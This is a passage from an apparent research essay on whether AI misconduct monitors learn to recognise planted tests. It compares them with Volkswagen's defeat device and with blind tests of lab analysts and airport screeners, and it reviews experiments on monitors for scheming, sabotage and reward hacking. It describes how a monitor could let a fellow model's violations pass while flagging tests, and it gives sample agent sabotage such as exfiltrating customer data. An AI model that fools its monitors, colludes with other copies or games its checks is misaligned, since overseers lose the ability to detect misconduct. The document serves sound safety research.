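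Cost also led the engineers to improve the cars' test recognition. In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They made the cars start in road mode and added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a laboratory test. Selection could similarly make a monitor better at recognising its tests. If a monitor raises false alarms on harmless traffic that resembles the tests, operators will favour variants that rely on a cue found only in tests.

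These cars passed the official tests for years, but researchers at West Virginia University tested three cars on the road and found that two emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and gave regulators false explanations for over a year before the company admitted the truth in September 2015. About 585,000 cars sold in the United States had the software. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty, a prosecutor called the scheme a "calculated offense", according to the Los Angeles Times (2017).

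The university researchers could measure a car's exhaust on any road, but nobody can check a monitor as freely in real use, because known real violations are so scarce.

### Three routes to recognition

An AI monitor could come to treat tests differently without any intent, by fitting to their surface features or by inferring that a case is staged. It could also do so as a deliberate strategy.

The simplest way a monitor can come to recognise its tests is by fitting to their surface features. Training adjusts a classifier towards whatever separates harmful examples from harmless ones. If every harmful example came from the same generator, the classifier can learn to detect that generator's style. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a similar case, in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison.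 Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison had always appeared in alternation, so these networks alternated between eating and not eating. They scored well until the researchers put the items in random order. A monitor that works like this has no concept of a test, and it will lose its advantage once the tests no longer share the feature.

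A language model can also infer that a case is staged, from an implausible plot or from general knowledge of how AI companies test their systems. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model may acquire this ability in its general training, before any operator selects it as a monitor, but selection can still shape how the monitor uses it. Operators will tend to replace a monitor that dismisses staged attacks as harmless exercises, because it scores worse, and to keep one that scores better by flagging them because an exercise obviously calls for a flag. The monitor need not intend to deceive anyone. New tests help less here than against fitting, because the model can find a scenario implausible the first time it reads it.

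A deliberate strategy would require much more. The monitor would need an aim of letting some violations pass, perhaps because another copy of the same model committed them. It would also have to understand that operators judge it by planted tests, and recognise those tests well enough to flag them while letting those violations pass. Selection on test scores would not necessarily give a monitor this aim, but it would not reliably remove it either, because a monitor that carried out the strategy well would score very highly.

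All of these produce high scores and low real recall, so operators can't tell from that pattern which one is the cause. Fitting requires the least of the monitor and seems the most likely explanation unless there is evidence of something more.

### When most violations are tests

Planted violations can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose operators plant one violation in every 10,000 items, and one item in 1,000,000 is a real violation. A million items then contain about 100 planted violations and one real one, so about 99% of violations are tests.

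Consider a monitor that has learned this ratio but has no cue to tell planted violations from real ones. Whatever its aims, it has reason to flag every violation it finds. A monitor that aims to catch misconduct will do so anyway, and one that aims only for a good score should do the same because each violation is almost certainly a test. Even a monitor that aimed to let real violations pass would face a 99% chance of failing a test each time it ignored a violation. Without a cue, the monitor can't treat the two kinds differently, so its recall on real violations will equal its measured recall.

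The more reliably a cue marks planted violations, the more likely it is that a violation without the cue is real. Suppose a million items contain 100 planted violations and one real one, and real violations never carry the cue. If 95% of the planted violations carry it, five do not, so a violation without the cue is still a test five times out of six. If 99% carry it, the odds are even. If 99.9% carry it, a violation without the cue is real ten times out of eleven, and a monitor could flag only violations with the cue with little risk of missing a test.

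Planting tests more often protects against a deliberate strategy, because the monitor would need a more reliable cue to tell tests from real violations. If operators planted one violation in every 1,000 items, a cue that appeared in 99% of these tests would still leave ten unmarked tests for every real violation.

It offers no such protection against fitting, and could make fitting worse. A classifier that has fitted itself to a cue doesn't calculate odds. Operators select it by its results on the violations they can grade, nearly all of which are tests. If every planted violation carries the cue, a monitor that flags only the cue would catch 100 of the 101 violations in a million items, with no false alarms. A monitor that ignored the cue, with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, would catch about 91 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Anyone who chose between them on these figures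 would keep the first, though it is useless for catching real violations.

### Are monitors themselves subject to evolution?

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written several essays on Landry's arguments, make a much wider claim about selection in a future AI system that maintains and replaces its own hardware and can run without people. They argue that the system's parts and their code vary, and that whatever helps a part persist or spread will become more common, even if the designers never intended it. The designers might add a controller to detect and correct harmful changes. But the controller can have errors too, and in *Deconfusing AI and evolution* Ellen asks what would correct those, and what would then correct the corrector.

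Remmelt Ellen (2025) argues in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* that we should expect the controller to fail, because evolution works through all the physical effects that the parts have on their surroundings, whereas a controller can respond only to what it detects and computes. Selection could therefore favour harmful effects that the controller never measures. *Designing for perpetual control* compares keeping such a system safe indefinitely to building a perpetual motion machine. Landry and Ellen conclude that no built-in control could stop such a system from eventually causing human extinction.

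A monitor is a correcting component in this sense, and operators select monitors on price, speed and how often colleagues complain about false alarms, as well as on test results. Some of these pressures favour monitors that flag less, and planted tests may not measure what is lost as a result. This part of the argument applies to monitors today and does not assume self-sustaining machines.

The rest is much less convincing. One commenter on *Deconfusing AI and evolution* points out that computers already copy software perfectly, and another suggests protecting the controller with redundant copies. Ellen replies that comparing copies will catch a flipped bit, but that it is unclear what would count as an error in a neural network's weights. This is a fair point about a system that keeps learning, but an ordinary monitor's weights stay the same until someone retrains or replaces it, so selection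 acts on it only then.

A critic in the discussion of *The control problem* argues that designers can deliberately give AI systems the restraint that evolution gave to children, and that Landry and Ellen's argument shows at most that control is unsolvable in practice. Ellen answers that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development. A commenter on *What if alignment is not enough* objects that the argument works only if a highly capable system fails to control its own parts, which is the point in dispute.

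Processes also differ in how closely they resemble natural selection. Boudry and Friederich make this point in *The Selfish Machine* against a related argument by Dan Hendrycks, who expects AI systems to evolve drives for self-preservation and dominance. Natural selection depends on repeated copying and variation, and there is little of either when an engineer occasionally chooses among six prompts. There would be far more if a program generated hundreds of prompts, scored them and made new ones from those that scored best.

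Operators can counter test recognition more directly. If the tests carry no cue, q is zero for every monitor and the score measures real recall. If test results never affect which monitors operators keep, a monitor gains nothing from recognising tests, although a language model might still recognise them. Operators can also change the tests, so that a monitor that relies on an old cue loses its advantage.

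None of these is easy to guarantee. Operators can't prove that a cue is absent. They can also hardly avoid acting on results. If a monitor misses a third of the seeded attacks, they should fix it, and the fix is a form of selection. New tests may share the old ones' quirks if the same model wrote both.

Operators can avoid an endless chain of correctors by measuring the monitor with tests that played no part in choosing it, such as tests that other people wrote and held back. Once operators use the results to choose the next monitor, those tests have become part of the selection, and the operators need new ones.

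## What blind and declared tests of human inspectors have shown

Testers have planted cases for human inspectors for decades, and the results show how much it matters whether the inspector knows that a case is a test (a declared test) or doesn't (a blind test).

### Drug-testing laboratories

In the 1970s the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) sent identical samples to drug-testing laboratories in two ways: by mail as an official test, and disguised as samples from patients. Most laboratories did acceptably on the declared samples, but many did poorly on the disguised ones. The laboratories could evidently do the chemistry, so they presumably handled the two sets differently. For example, they may have given the declared samples to their best analysts or run them twice.

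*Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) described a larger CDC study of thirteen laboratories that served 262 methadone treatment centres. The centres submitted prepared urine samples disguised as patients' samples. Individual laboratories missed from 11% to 94% of the barbiturate samples and from 19% to 100% of the amphetamine samples. The laboratories had done better on samples they knew were tests.

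The declared samples in these studies were labelled as tests, so the results show roughly what happens when an inspector identifies every test (q = 100% in the previous section's model). A crime laboratory in Texas has counted how often inspectors recognise tests that someone has tried to hide.

### The Houston blind quality programme

The Houston Forensic Science Center has planted blind cases among its analysts' work since 2015. A quality division, separate from the laboratory sections, makes up the cases and submits them through the normal route. According to the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016), analysts in every crime laboratory in the country know when they are taking an ordinary proficiency test.

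Between September 2015 and December 2018, the center submitted 973 blind cases to six sections, including toxicology and firearms. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised 51 (5.7%) as tests. In the model from the previous section, recognition at that rate could raise measured recall by at most 5.7 points, and by about one point if real recall were 80%.

That is reassuring, with two reservations. The count can include only the suspicions the center learned of, so it would miss an analyst who quietly took more care over an odd-looking case. The average over six sections could also hide a section where analysts often recognised the tests. If all 51 had come from a section that completed 150 tests, its analysts would have recognised about a third of them.

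The center's blood alcohol tests show how to spread planted cases over a range of difficulty. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes 317 blind cases, of which 89 contained no alcohol and 228 contained it at one of five concentrations. The lowest was 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the usual legal limit for American drivers, where a small error is most likely to put a result on the wrong side of the limit.

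In the firearms section, examiners reported 51 blind cases (the same number by coincidence) between December 2015 and June 2021. None of their 570 determinations was unsatisfactory, but when the right answer was "same gun" or "different gun", they called 40.3% of the comparisons inconclusive. An inspector who may decline to answer can therefore have a perfect record and still be of limited use. So can an AI monitor that may return "uncertain", and its operators have to decide beforehand whether that verdict counts as a catch.

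### Fictional weapons in X-ray images

Airports plant tests far more often. In threat image projection (TIP), software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software added the item. If it did, the screener examines the image again without the item; otherwise, staff search the bag. The software records every hit and miss and calculates each screener's hit rate, which is recall on the projected threats.

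Screeners know that TIP is testing them but not which bags contain a test, so TIP falls between declared and blind testing. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to suggestions about radar operators and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent described as common in 1964.

The European Union prescribes extra training for screeners whose TIP hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores. This is selection in the sense used here, although a screener's habits don't pass to a successor the way a copied prompt does. False alarms also slow the queue, because each one means searching a bag. If the projected weapons carry a cue, all the conditions for test recognition are present to some degree.

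*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, compared TIP results with blind tests at one European airport. The data, from July 2015 to June 2019, covered about 1.2 million projected threats and nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the covert item. So TIP can help to identify weaker screeners, at least at that airport. An earlier comparison by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another.

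Screeners caught 79% of the covert items but a larger share of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP score of 90% to catch 90% of actual threats. The average TIP hit rate rose over the four years. It was below 90% in each of the first five half-years, but by the end so many screeners were near the maximum that the scores barely distinguished them.

Test recognition could explain why scores on planted tests rose and were well above scores on blind ones. But experience, training and better recruitment would also raise TIP scores, and Buser and colleagues could not separate these effects from growing familiarity with the images. Yearly covert results would help, because real skill should raise those too, but Buser and colleagues report only a four-year average.

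Memory of particular images was probably not the main cause. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images, one for each type of X-ray machine, and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. A screener who stayed for all four years and saw the average number of projections would have seen about 2,800, or each image roughly once. But the library showed each weapon from four angles, so the screener would have seen the same weapon four or five times, which may be enough to remember an unusual one.

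Projected weapons can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images from a European airport, and 34% of the images were rated unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through solid objects, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A fault of this kind appeared in 65% of the images of loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

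Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, then measured how much such faults help screeners find threats. They gave the same 600 images, with and without the threats, to 83 other screeners. Threats at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but threats that seemed to penetrate other objects were not. The researchers estimate that removing the badly aligned images would raise the miss rate at the airport from 11.7% to 12.8%.

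An obvious cue in about one image in six therefore added only about one point to the hit rate. Part of that gain may not be test recognition, since a crooked bomb might be noticed by someone who had never heard of TIP. However, the ratings could capture only faults that screeners consciously noticed, and a subtler cue could have a larger effect. Most of the gap between TIP and covert results could also arise because many projected weapons are badly hidden and so easy to find.

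Screeners are harder to tell apart when they all score high. In the first half-year of Buser and colleagues' data, 93 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between screeners and the rest was chance. By the last half-year, when everyone's scores were close to the maximum, the same reliability took 189 projections per screener. An engineer would have the same difficulty choosing between several AI monitors that all score 98% on an old test set.

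The system at this airport also provided no usable false alarm rate. Screeners reject many bags for carrying too much liquid or for electronics left inside, and the records did not separate these rejections from mistaken alarms. Other TIP systems can measure false alarms because they insert images of entire bags, some of them harmless. These systems work only where screeners can't see the real bag.

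### Covert tests at US airports

*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported a far worse result for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers in the United States. Undercover investigators from its parent department, Homeland Security, got mock explosives or banned weapons past checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Screeners caught the other three, a rate of about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 12%.

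The number came from officials briefed on the results, and no public document confirms it. Roth, the department's inspector general, told Congress that the results were classified, but he called them "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across all eight airports tested (*TSA*, 2015).

This 4% comes from tests of the checkpoint as a whole, while TIP hit rates of around 90% measure one person looking at one X-ray image, so the gap does not show that screeners had learned to catch only the fictional weapons. Roth's auditors found failures in technology and procedures as well as human error. Roth (2016) adds in *Frustrated Travelers* that the tests covered the software that interprets body scans. In one test that Fishel and colleagues describe, an agent set off a metal detector, and the screener who then patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. A TIP score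 could not have predicted that miss because the explosive was never in a bag.

The testers may also have been unusually good at hiding things. In 2013 the TSA's administrator, John Pistole, dismissed failures to catch the government's testers by calling the testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. This is a reasonable objection to treating any red-team result as a measure of everyday recall, including the results of METR's attacks on Anthropic's monitor. It seems weaker for the 2015 tests, because Roth said that ordinary auditors had carried them out without special knowledge or training.

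The European airport allows a fairer comparison because its covert tests and TIP involved the same screeners and the same categories of weapon, and because Buser and colleagues left out tests in which the item was on the person's body. The hit rate in the covert tests was 79%, which was lower than the TIP hit rate but far above 4%.

Staff can undermine covert tests by warning each other. DHS OIG (2006), a report from the inspector general's office, examined whether this had happened at San Francisco airport. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US airport officials cheated on screening tests*, staff of the TSA and of the private company that ran the checkpoints tracked undercover testers on surveillance cameras and radioed their descriptions to the screeners. They sometimes also explained how the testers had hidden the contraband. The warnings compromised nearly a year of tests.

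Around the time of other tests in April 2006, an official in the TSA's security operations office emailed staff with the subject line "Notice of Possible Security Test". The email described the testers' appearance and method, according to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009). In both cases screeners received the cue from colleagues, so a more realistic fake bomb would not have helped.

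Even without cheating, results can depend on who runs the test. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), from the US government's audit office, compared detection rates when airport staff and headquarters staff ran the same covert tests, about 15,600 in all. The rates are secret, but GAO concluded that the TSA could not ensure the quality of the airport-run programme's results.

### When targets are rare

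Planted tests can also change the performance they measure. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find a target come to need stronger evidence before they report one.

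Airports use TIP partly to counter this effect. Real bombs almost never appear, but at the European airport TIP put a fictional threat into 2.9% of images. The TIP hit rate therefore describes screeners who see a threat several times an hour on a busy lane, and they would probably miss more if the airport switched TIP off. Based on Wolfe and colleagues' figures, threats in 2.9% of images are still rare enough to cause many misses.

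Direct evidence that frequent testing improves real screening is thinner. Schneier (2007), in *New TSA Report*, quotes press coverage of a classified TSA report on San Francisco, where screeners were tested several times a day and found about 80% of fake bombs. According to the report, this was because constant testing makes screeners "more suspicious as well as more capable" of recognising bomb parts. That fits the prevalence effect, but staff at this airport had also tipped off screeners, and its checkpoints may have differed from others in many ways.

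TIP could make screeners less careful. Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional item. They recommend frequent covert tests as well, partly so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

### Reused check questions in crowd work

Companies that pay many people online to label data often mix in check questions with known answers, and they reject workers who get too many wrong. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, showed that workers who cooperate can identify these questions, because the set of checks has to be small and its questions recur more often than ordinary ones. Varying the questions or generating them automatically did not reliably prevent workers from identifying them.

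The pattern of repetition can reveal that such a question is a test, even if nothing in its wording does. An airport's reviewers could remove every crooked bomb from a threat image projection (TIP) library and still leave this kind of cue. Workers who pool what they have seen can find it much sooner than one worker, who could hardly use it alone.

### How AI monitors differ from inspectors

The drug laboratories did worse on blind samples because they took extra care with declared ones. A monitor that reads every transcript with the same prompt and settings can't do this unless it recognises a test and responds differently. But if its operators know that an outside evaluator will test it next week, they can raise its output limit, repair its prompt or substitute a better model. The evaluator would then be measuring a setup that isn't used on everyday traffic, even if the monitor didn't recognise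 the test.

AI monitors normally cannot warn each other about tests as the San Francisco staff did, but all copies of a model share any cue for recognizing tests that it learned in training. A human screener who learns to spot test bombs by their poor alignment can pass on the trick only by telling colleagues, and may leave the job without doing so.

Another difference is that crowd workers may remember questions they have seen before, while a monitor with fixed weights and no record of past cases won't, however often its operators rerun the same known-answer tests. Reusing the tests becomes a problem only when operators use the results to select a monitor.

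People also tire. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. AI monitors don't tire over a shift, but Anthropic's tests showed that very long transcripts can lower their recall.

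A monitor that judges each transcript separately should be no more likely to miss a violation after ten thousand harmless transcripts, so planted tests are unlikely to improve its detection the way they may improve a screener's. A monitor could still lean towards "pass" if its prompt or training data implied that violations were very rare, but planting more tests in live traffic would not change that. But the people who read a monitor's alerts can tire and stop expecting to find anything, so the airport evidence applies to them fairly directly.

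The largest difference is how much testing is possible. Houston needed more than three years to collect 901 results, from analysts doing six different kinds of work. An AI company could run that many transcripts through a monitor in an afternoon. It could then change one detail in each, such as an unfamiliar company name, and give the altered set to an identical copy of the monitor. Comparing the verdicts would show whether the detail affects them. Nobody can do this with a screener who has already seen the bag, so the airport researchers could only estimate such effects by comparing many people and images.

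The same speed allows far more selection than an airport gets from retraining or replacing its weaker screeners a few times a year. The airport's badly aligned bombs added only about one point to the hit rate, which is a poor guide to what this faster process could do with a cue of similar strength.

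## Experiments on monitors tuned against synthetic violations

Operators who choose a monitor by its results on constructed violations hope that it will also catch real ones. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) came close to testing whether it does in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. They tuned monitors only on synthetic transcripts and then tried them on transcripts of another kind. The monitors looked for scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues a goal of its own while seeming to cooperate. Each monitor was a language model with a prompt that read only the user's messages, the agent's actions and their results, not the agent's written reasoning.

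### How the synthetic transcripts were made

In STRIDE, the first of two programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a whole transcript at once from a setting, an ordinary task and, in half the cases, a hidden aim such as diverting computing power. Claude Sonnet 4 then judges whether the transcript came from a real agent or from a model imitating one, and scores its realism from 1 to 10. Gemini revises the transcript until it scores at least 7, which usually takes three or four rounds. At first Claude sometimes flagged the misconduct as unrealistic and Gemini removed it, so the researchers had to instruct both models to leave it in place. A high score shows only that Claude detected few signs of fabrication, and another model might detect more.

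The second program, Gloom, uses two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One acts as the agent, and the other simulates the computer by generating the output of each command. In one transcript, the agent speeds up a financial company's slow database, then adds a job that it describes as monitoring but that sends customers' social security numbers to an outside server every 15 minutes.

The researchers also checked that each transcript showed the intended behaviour. Keeping only those that another monitor flagged as scheming would have excluded the cases that monitors tend to miss, so the researchers gave the checking model the hidden aim, and it only had to confirm that the agent had carried it out. They kept 1,000 transcripts from each program, half of them scheming.

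The researchers used ControlArena, a collection of environments in which agents run real commands on isolated computers. They collected 7,500 transcripts from three agent models in five settings, such as cloud configuration and office email. In half of these, the agent had received a secret instruction to do something harmful, and the researchers removed that instruction before the monitor read the transcript. They kept a sabotage attempt only if an automatic check confirmed that it had worked, which excluded about 49% of the runs with a secret instruction.

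These agents were instructed to commit the violations, so the test transcripts are also seeded attacks. The experiment measures how well tuning on one kind of constructed violation transfers to a more realistic constructed kind, but not how well it transfers to violations that nobody staged.

### Where more tuning stopped helping

Storf and colleagues scored each monitor by its average recall over false alarm rates from zero to 20%, a measure called partial AUROC. A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.1. Operators with a lot of traffic would need a false alarm rate far below 20%, and a high score doesn't guarantee good recall at such low rates.

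The researchers compared three levels of tuning:

- In the lightest, they tried 15 prompts with three models and kept the combination that did best on the synthetic transcripts.
- In human refinement, they grouped a monitor's mistakes, wrote five versions of the prompt to address one group, and kept the best version. They did this up to three times.
- In the heaviest, software rewrote the prompt automatically in response to the monitor's errors.

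The lightest method worked well. The prompts selected with it scored 0.866 on the test when chosen on STRIDE transcripts and 0.853 when chosen on Gloom. Prompts that did better on synthetic transcripts also tended to do better on the test. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the worst, median and best prompts on STRIDE ranked in the same order on the test. The best prompt on Gloom did slightly worse on the test than the median one, but the difference was within the margin of error.

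Human refinement also helped when the starting prompt was weak. One prompt began as a single sentence asking for a suspicion score. After refinement on Gloom, it reached 0.895 on the test, the highest result among the prompted frontier models.

Further tuning of a prompt that had already won the first comparison mostly left its test score unchanged or lowered it. The one significant gain came from human refinement on STRIDE. The researchers describe a "whack-a-mole" pattern. For example, an instruction to be more suspicious of file deletions affects the monitor's verdict on every transcript, so it fixes some mistakes and causes others.

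They also report that heavier tuning increasingly exploited quirks of the synthetic transcripts. One automatically written prompt contains separate advice for content moderation, recruitment and resource allocation, and a warning about agents that turn borderline decisions into permanent "precedents". This may suit model-written scenarios about scheming, but much of it has little to do with an agent that hides a backdoor in a cloud configuration.

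Even so, the evidence for overfitting is fairly weak. Clear overfitting would raise the training score while lowering the test score, but further tuning didn't significantly improve scores on the synthetic transcripts either. The researchers also tuned a prompt on 1,000 separate ControlArena transcripts, and it scored only 0.81 on the test, so the difference between synthetic and test transcripts can't fully explain why scores levelled off. The monitors may have been close to the limit of what they could detect from actions alone.

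Training a model's weights gives it more room to overfit than changing its prompt, so the team also fine-tuned an open model, Kimi K2.6, on the 2,000 synthetic transcripts. The table compares this with other ways of tuning the same model, using the same measure:

| Test setting | No tuning | Best of 15 prompts | Human refinement | Automatic rewriting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
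| Digital assistant | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Cloud configuration | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Evaluation code | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Long office tasks | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Choosing a good prompt brought most of the gain, and fine-tuning added no measurable improvement overall. But the team deliberately kept the fine-tuning light, so the pilot is weak evidence about what heavier training would do. At higher learning rates, the monitor began to answer almost only 1 or 10, the two scores in its training examples, and its results on held-out synthetic transcripts got worse. The pilot's scores are also somewhat inflated because the team dropped transcripts over 24,000 tokens, including 45% of the long office tasks.

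### Training on misconduct that is easy to build

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, found a much larger loss when they trained a monitor on one kind of misconduct and tested it on another. Their benchmark has 3,010 samples, half of them misconduct and half harmless responses to the same requests. It covers safety and permission violations, such as insecure code; sycophancy and bias, where a hint steers a model to a wrong answer; and specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in a task instead of doing it.

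In the first experiment, 22 language models served as monitors without extra training. Their miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54, so choosing by recall alone would often have meant picking a monitor that simply flags more. Asking monitors to quote their evidence also reduced misses on safety violations but led to many more false alarms.

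Yang and colleagues then built 153,581 training examples and fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Training on safety violations in code cut its miss rate on new examples of the same kind from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But this monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code. When they trained the model on all the examples, it missed 70% of specification gaming, up from 49% before any training. The researchers treat specification gaming as a kind of violation the model had not seen in training. Operators who tested the first monitor only with planted safety violations in code would have seen it catch all of them, and would not have noticed that it had become worse at catching specification gaming.

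Some of this loss may come from a higher threshold for flagging rather than a weaker ability to detect violations. Training on all the examples also lowered false alarms overall. Because the monitor gave only yes-or-no verdicts, the results don't show whether a lower threshold would have restored its recall. By contrast, the monitor trained on sycophancy in question answering missed few violations of almost any kind, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses.

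Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *RH-Detect*. They combined public datasets of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the intended task. For each of six sources, they trained a detector without that source and then tested it on that source. On five of the six, training raised the detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random violation higher than a random harmless item.

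Two differences from Yang and colleagues' experiment may explain this. A detector trained on data from several research groups can rely less on the quirks of any one group's data, and AUROC doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. The new cases were also still examples of reward hacking. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), detectors transferred well between sycophancy and needless length, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77 (0.5 is chance). When either the training or the test involved cheating on code, the AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62.

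A monitor's performance also depends on how its training examples are labelled. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled the same coding sessions in two ways, one counting every attempt to cheat, such as deleting a failing test, and the other counting only attempts that fooled the grader. In sessions where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained on the success-only labels had an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.133 to 0.650 for telling attempts from honest work on the same problem, while monitors trained on the attempt labels reached 0.962 to 0.998. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the monitor usually scored honest work as more suspicious than cheating, presumably because its training had treated failed cheating as harmless. Storf and colleagues' test left out failed sabotage, so it could not have exposed this weakness.

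### Fresh and naturally occurring cases

A monitor that does worse on new cases can look overfitted when those cases are just harder. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a filter called Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The paper suggests that the filter had overfitted to the public prompts or that its training data had included them. But the public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones phrased harmful requests in professional language.

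*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that every monitor it tested relied on explicit wording as a sign of harm. Such a monitor would do worse on the professional prompts than on the public ones, even with no prior exposure to the public ones. Training on reworded requests narrowed this gap but somewhat reduced accuracy on harmless text.

Natural examples of misconduct are hard to collect. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) wanted examples of agents cheating on machine learning research tasks, but agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, and the cheating they found was of only a few types. Their benchmark therefore combines 41 transcripts of natural cheating with 128 in which a model inserted the cheating afterwards. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found an average of 73% of the cheating commands in each transcript.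 Because this average includes both natural and inserted cheating, it can't show whether natural cheating is harder to find. A language model also screened for natural cases before people checked them, so the benchmark excludes any that the model missed.

### Fitting a style or recognising a test

None of these experiments shows a monitor detecting that it was being tested. For example, a monitor that has learned to associate scheming with talk about setting precedents will miss agents that scheme without such talk, but this error involves no inference about who wrote the transcript or why.

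To show that a monitor had recognised a test, researchers would have to keep the violation the same and vary only the signs that it was staged. These experiments also varied the kind, difficulty, length or labelling of the violations. They are evidence of overfitting to constructed violations, the simplest of the three routes to test recognition, but not of evaluation awareness.

Overfitting and recognition can be hard to separate in a single transcript. Storf and colleagues' monitors caught some agents partly because the agents' code comments mentioned making something "subtle". An agent ordered to hide its actions may write such comments more often than one that schemes unprompted. If so, the comments would inflate the monitor's score on seeded attacks, even though they are also good evidence of bad intent.

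### Why reused test sets did less damage than feared

Machine learning researchers have long worried that years of choosing models on the same test set would make its scores meaningless. Two studies in 2019 found less of this effect than many had expected. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues closely followed the original procedure to collect new test images for ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to models having adapted to the old test.

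*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could check their progress repeatedly on one set of data, while a separate set decided the final ranking. The paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Storf and colleagues' simple comparison of prompts is consistent with this, since the monitor chosen on synthetic transcripts was usually also better on the test.

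This is less reassuring for a monitor's operators if they have only a few planted tests. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images. If 1,000 models all had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent errors, the best score would be only about 0.6 points too high by luck. In the earlier example, with twenty monitors and 50 planted tests, the best score was ten points too high.

Another difference is that operators may fine-tune a monitor on the attacks it missed, which turns those attacks, including their quirks, into training data. ImageNet models are trained on images separate from the test set, and Kaggle competitors see a score but not the answers.

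Both studies also compared data from nearly the same source. They tested the effect of reusing a test set, not the effect of replacing real cases with constructed ones. The drop in ImageNet scores shows how much a score can fall even when people try to reproduce the original conditions.

### Judges that change after a model update

Replacing the model behind a monitor can also change its verdicts in ways nobody intended. The evidence for this comes from language-model judges that grade papers, essays and research proposals, not from monitors that look for misconduct.

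*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of two model families judge the same papers. The share accepted fell by 52 percentage points between versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between versions of Gemini. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance, and rerunning a judge changed the verdict on at most five papers. Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise papers that first appeared months after its release. It accepted all 11 of the decided papers that it said it recognised, when about five acceptances would have been expected. A model's claim to recognise something is therefore poor evidence that it does, but the claim may still be associated with a different verdict.

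A newer judge may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring, and all five altered the judge's severity, in no consistent direction. The judges' agreement with human graders also changed in four of the five cases, although the study had predicted it would stay about the same. Upgrades don't reliably make a judge more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of one model family and successive releases of another, and found a robust gain at only one step, between two of the smallest models.

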